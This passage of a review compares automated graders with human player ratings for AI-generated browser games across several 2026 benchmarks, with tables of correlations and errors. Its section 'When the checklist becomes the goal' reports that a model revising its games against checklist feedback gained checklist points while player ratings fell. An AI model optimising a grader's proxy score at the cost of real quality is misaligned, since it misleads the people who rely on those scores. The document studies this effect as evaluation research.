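| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 | 71.9 | 26.9 | 74.3 | 27.8 |
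| GLM-5.3 | 25 | 60.4 | 24.5 | 72.5 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 21 | 51.0 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 19.5 |

Opus 5 gains the most and moves just ahead of Fable 5.1 with the players. It failed the gates on seven of the 30 Easy tasks but on none of the 40 Medium ones, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Something other than difficulty, such as a service problem that day, may have caused these failures.

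When games that didn't work are included as zeros, checklist scores and player ratings rank the eight models similarly, with a correlation of 0.81. Without those games, the correlation falls to 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight models. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the games that didn't work. Among the working games, six of the eight models average between 69 and 75 on the checklist, while their player ratings range from 19.5 to 38.0.

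Counting failures as zero is still the better default, as it is for incomplete output. But the resulting average combines how often a model produces a working game with how good those games are. Reporting the pass rate and the average rating of the passing games would show them separately.

Other benchmarks have found better agreement between automated and human scores when comparing each model's averages. *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models build 97 games each. An agent read the code and tested the running game for required and bonus features, while people judged the player experience and visual quality. Across the models, the agent's average scores and people's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.83.

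*OCTAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a ranking can be right even when many of the individual judgements are doubtful, since a judge can be too strict with every system and still put them in the right order. Its automated judge reads a game's source code without running it. The judge agreed with a person on only 62% of the 241 requirements that both had checked, and it failed 81 that the person thought the game had met. Yet across the eight systems with enough data, the pass rates from people and from the judge had a rank correlation of 0.95.

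### When the checklist becomes the goal

The AAAWorld researchers also had GPT-6 Astra revise its games for the 15 Challenge tasks three times, with four kinds of instructions. The revised games aren't one-shot results, but they show what happens when a model works towards the checklist. The table gives the average change from the first version to the fourth, over two harnesses:

| What the model received | Change in checklist score | Change in player rating |
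|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions to extend, test and polish | +2.3 | −0.3 |
| The checklist report | +4.0 | −3.4 |
| Short critiques from game developers | +2.5 | +3.2 |
| Players' ratings and comments | +2.9 | +5.1 |

Checklist feedback raised the checklist score the most and was the only kind that clearly lowered the players' rating. The first versions already scored about 88 on the checklist, so the model had few points left to gain, and in trying to gain them it probably disturbed parts of the game that people had liked. Under the Codex harness, the typical player's grade for at least one of the four qualities fell in nearly half of the revision steps.

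The advantage of player feedback is partly inflated, because 159 of the 420 final ratings came from people who had commented on earlier versions of the same game and may have been pleased to see their suggestions in it. Without those raters, player feedback still leads checklist feedback, but by 3.7 points instead of 8.9 in the Codex harness and by 5.0 instead of 7.9 in the OpenCode harness. The evidence covers only one model and 15 tasks.

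### Training a model to rate like a player

Collecting a dozen ratings per game is expensive, so the researchers trained AI reviewers to predict them. They used games from 205 tasks for training and kept games from 25 other tasks for the final test. One reviewer, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, looked at 16 frames from a recording of a person playing. A smaller one, with 9 billion parameters, played the game itself and then scored it. On the test games, they compared with untrained models as follows:

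| Reviewer | Average error in points | Rank correlation with people | Clear pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings: Qwen 35B, untrained | 30.5 | 0.380 | 77.2% |
| Recordings: GPT-6 Astra, untrained | 24.8 | 0.381 | 76.3% |
| Recordings: Qwen 35B, trained | 7.5 | 0.383 | 77.4% |
| Own play: Qwen 9B, untrained | 34.6 | 0.268 | 61.4% |
| Own play: Qwen 9B, trained | 7.9 | 0.322 | 69.8% |

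"Clear pairs" are two games for the same task whose human ratings differ by more than chance would explain.

Training cut the average error of the model that watched recordings by three quarters, but it barely changed how that model ranked the games. The model mainly learned the scale that people use, where a typical game gets about 40. That is useful, but a low error is easy to achieve when the ratings are close together. The published confidence interval implies that the ratings of Astra's 30 Easy games have a standard deviation of only about 5 points, so always guessing their average would be off by about 4 points. Weaker models' games vary more. A comparison with a reviewer that always answers "40" would show how much of the improvement comes from judging the games better.

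The 9B model did get better at ordering the games it played, though the gain comes to about 13 of 162 pairs.

When GPT-6 Astra graded games with a checklist, its scores had a correlation of 0.174 with the players' ratings. When it simply rated 16 frames, with no training, the correlation was 0.381. The two figures come from different sets of games and slightly different versions of the human score, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the checklist was a bigger weakness than the model.

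### Software agents that play and grade

PlaytestArena, a benchmark from May 2026, uses an agent to play and grade games, and its scores agree closely with people's. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 200 browser-game tasks, which have prompts of about 130 tokens. Human experts wrote 1,548 criteria for them, five to 17 per game. An agent running GPT-5.5 looks at the screen, plays with mouse and keyboard, and marks each criterion as a pass or a fail. The game's score is the share of criteria it passes.

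People who played the same 200 games agreed with the agent on 87.9% of the criteria, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (91.4%). The agent's and the players' game scores had a rank correlation of 0.89.

The high correlation in PlaytestArena doesn't contradict the 0.174 in *AAAWorld*, because people were answering a different question. In PlaytestArena, people marked the same list of criteria as the agent, and experts had limited that list to things anyone can observe. It could include "the spawn rate increases each wave" but not "the difficulty curve feels right". The high correlation shows that an agent can check whether a game does what the prompt asked, but not that players would enjoy the games with high scores.

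Two other benchmarks also found that automated graders do best on plain questions about whether something works. In *SWE-Game* (2026), scripts that replay inputs and inspect the state of the game accepted 91% of the behaviours that people had labelled correct and caught 94% of the defective ones. In *WebGameBench* (2026), an agent matched human reviewers 85% of the time on whether a game was usable. When it also had to separate excellent games from merely usable ones, the agreement fell to 50%, mostly because it marked down games that people considered excellent. (That test covered only 43 games.)

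A good game can also get a failing grade because the agent plays it badly. Huang and colleagues inspected 50 of the agent's sessions and found that it had understood the game and played it sensibly in 46. In one of the clear mistakes, it missed a small, faint button and concluded that the game couldn't start. In fast platform games, it was sometimes impossible to tell whether a jump was too difficult or the agent was too slow.

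In PlaytestArena, three models averaged 29.7% when they wrote the whole game in one completion and 52.2% with OpenGame, a system that builds, runs and inspects the game over several rounds. The average rose to 66.8% when a second agent, which couldn't see the criteria, played each version and reported faults. When a person replaced that agent on 50 of the games, scores were higher in every round.
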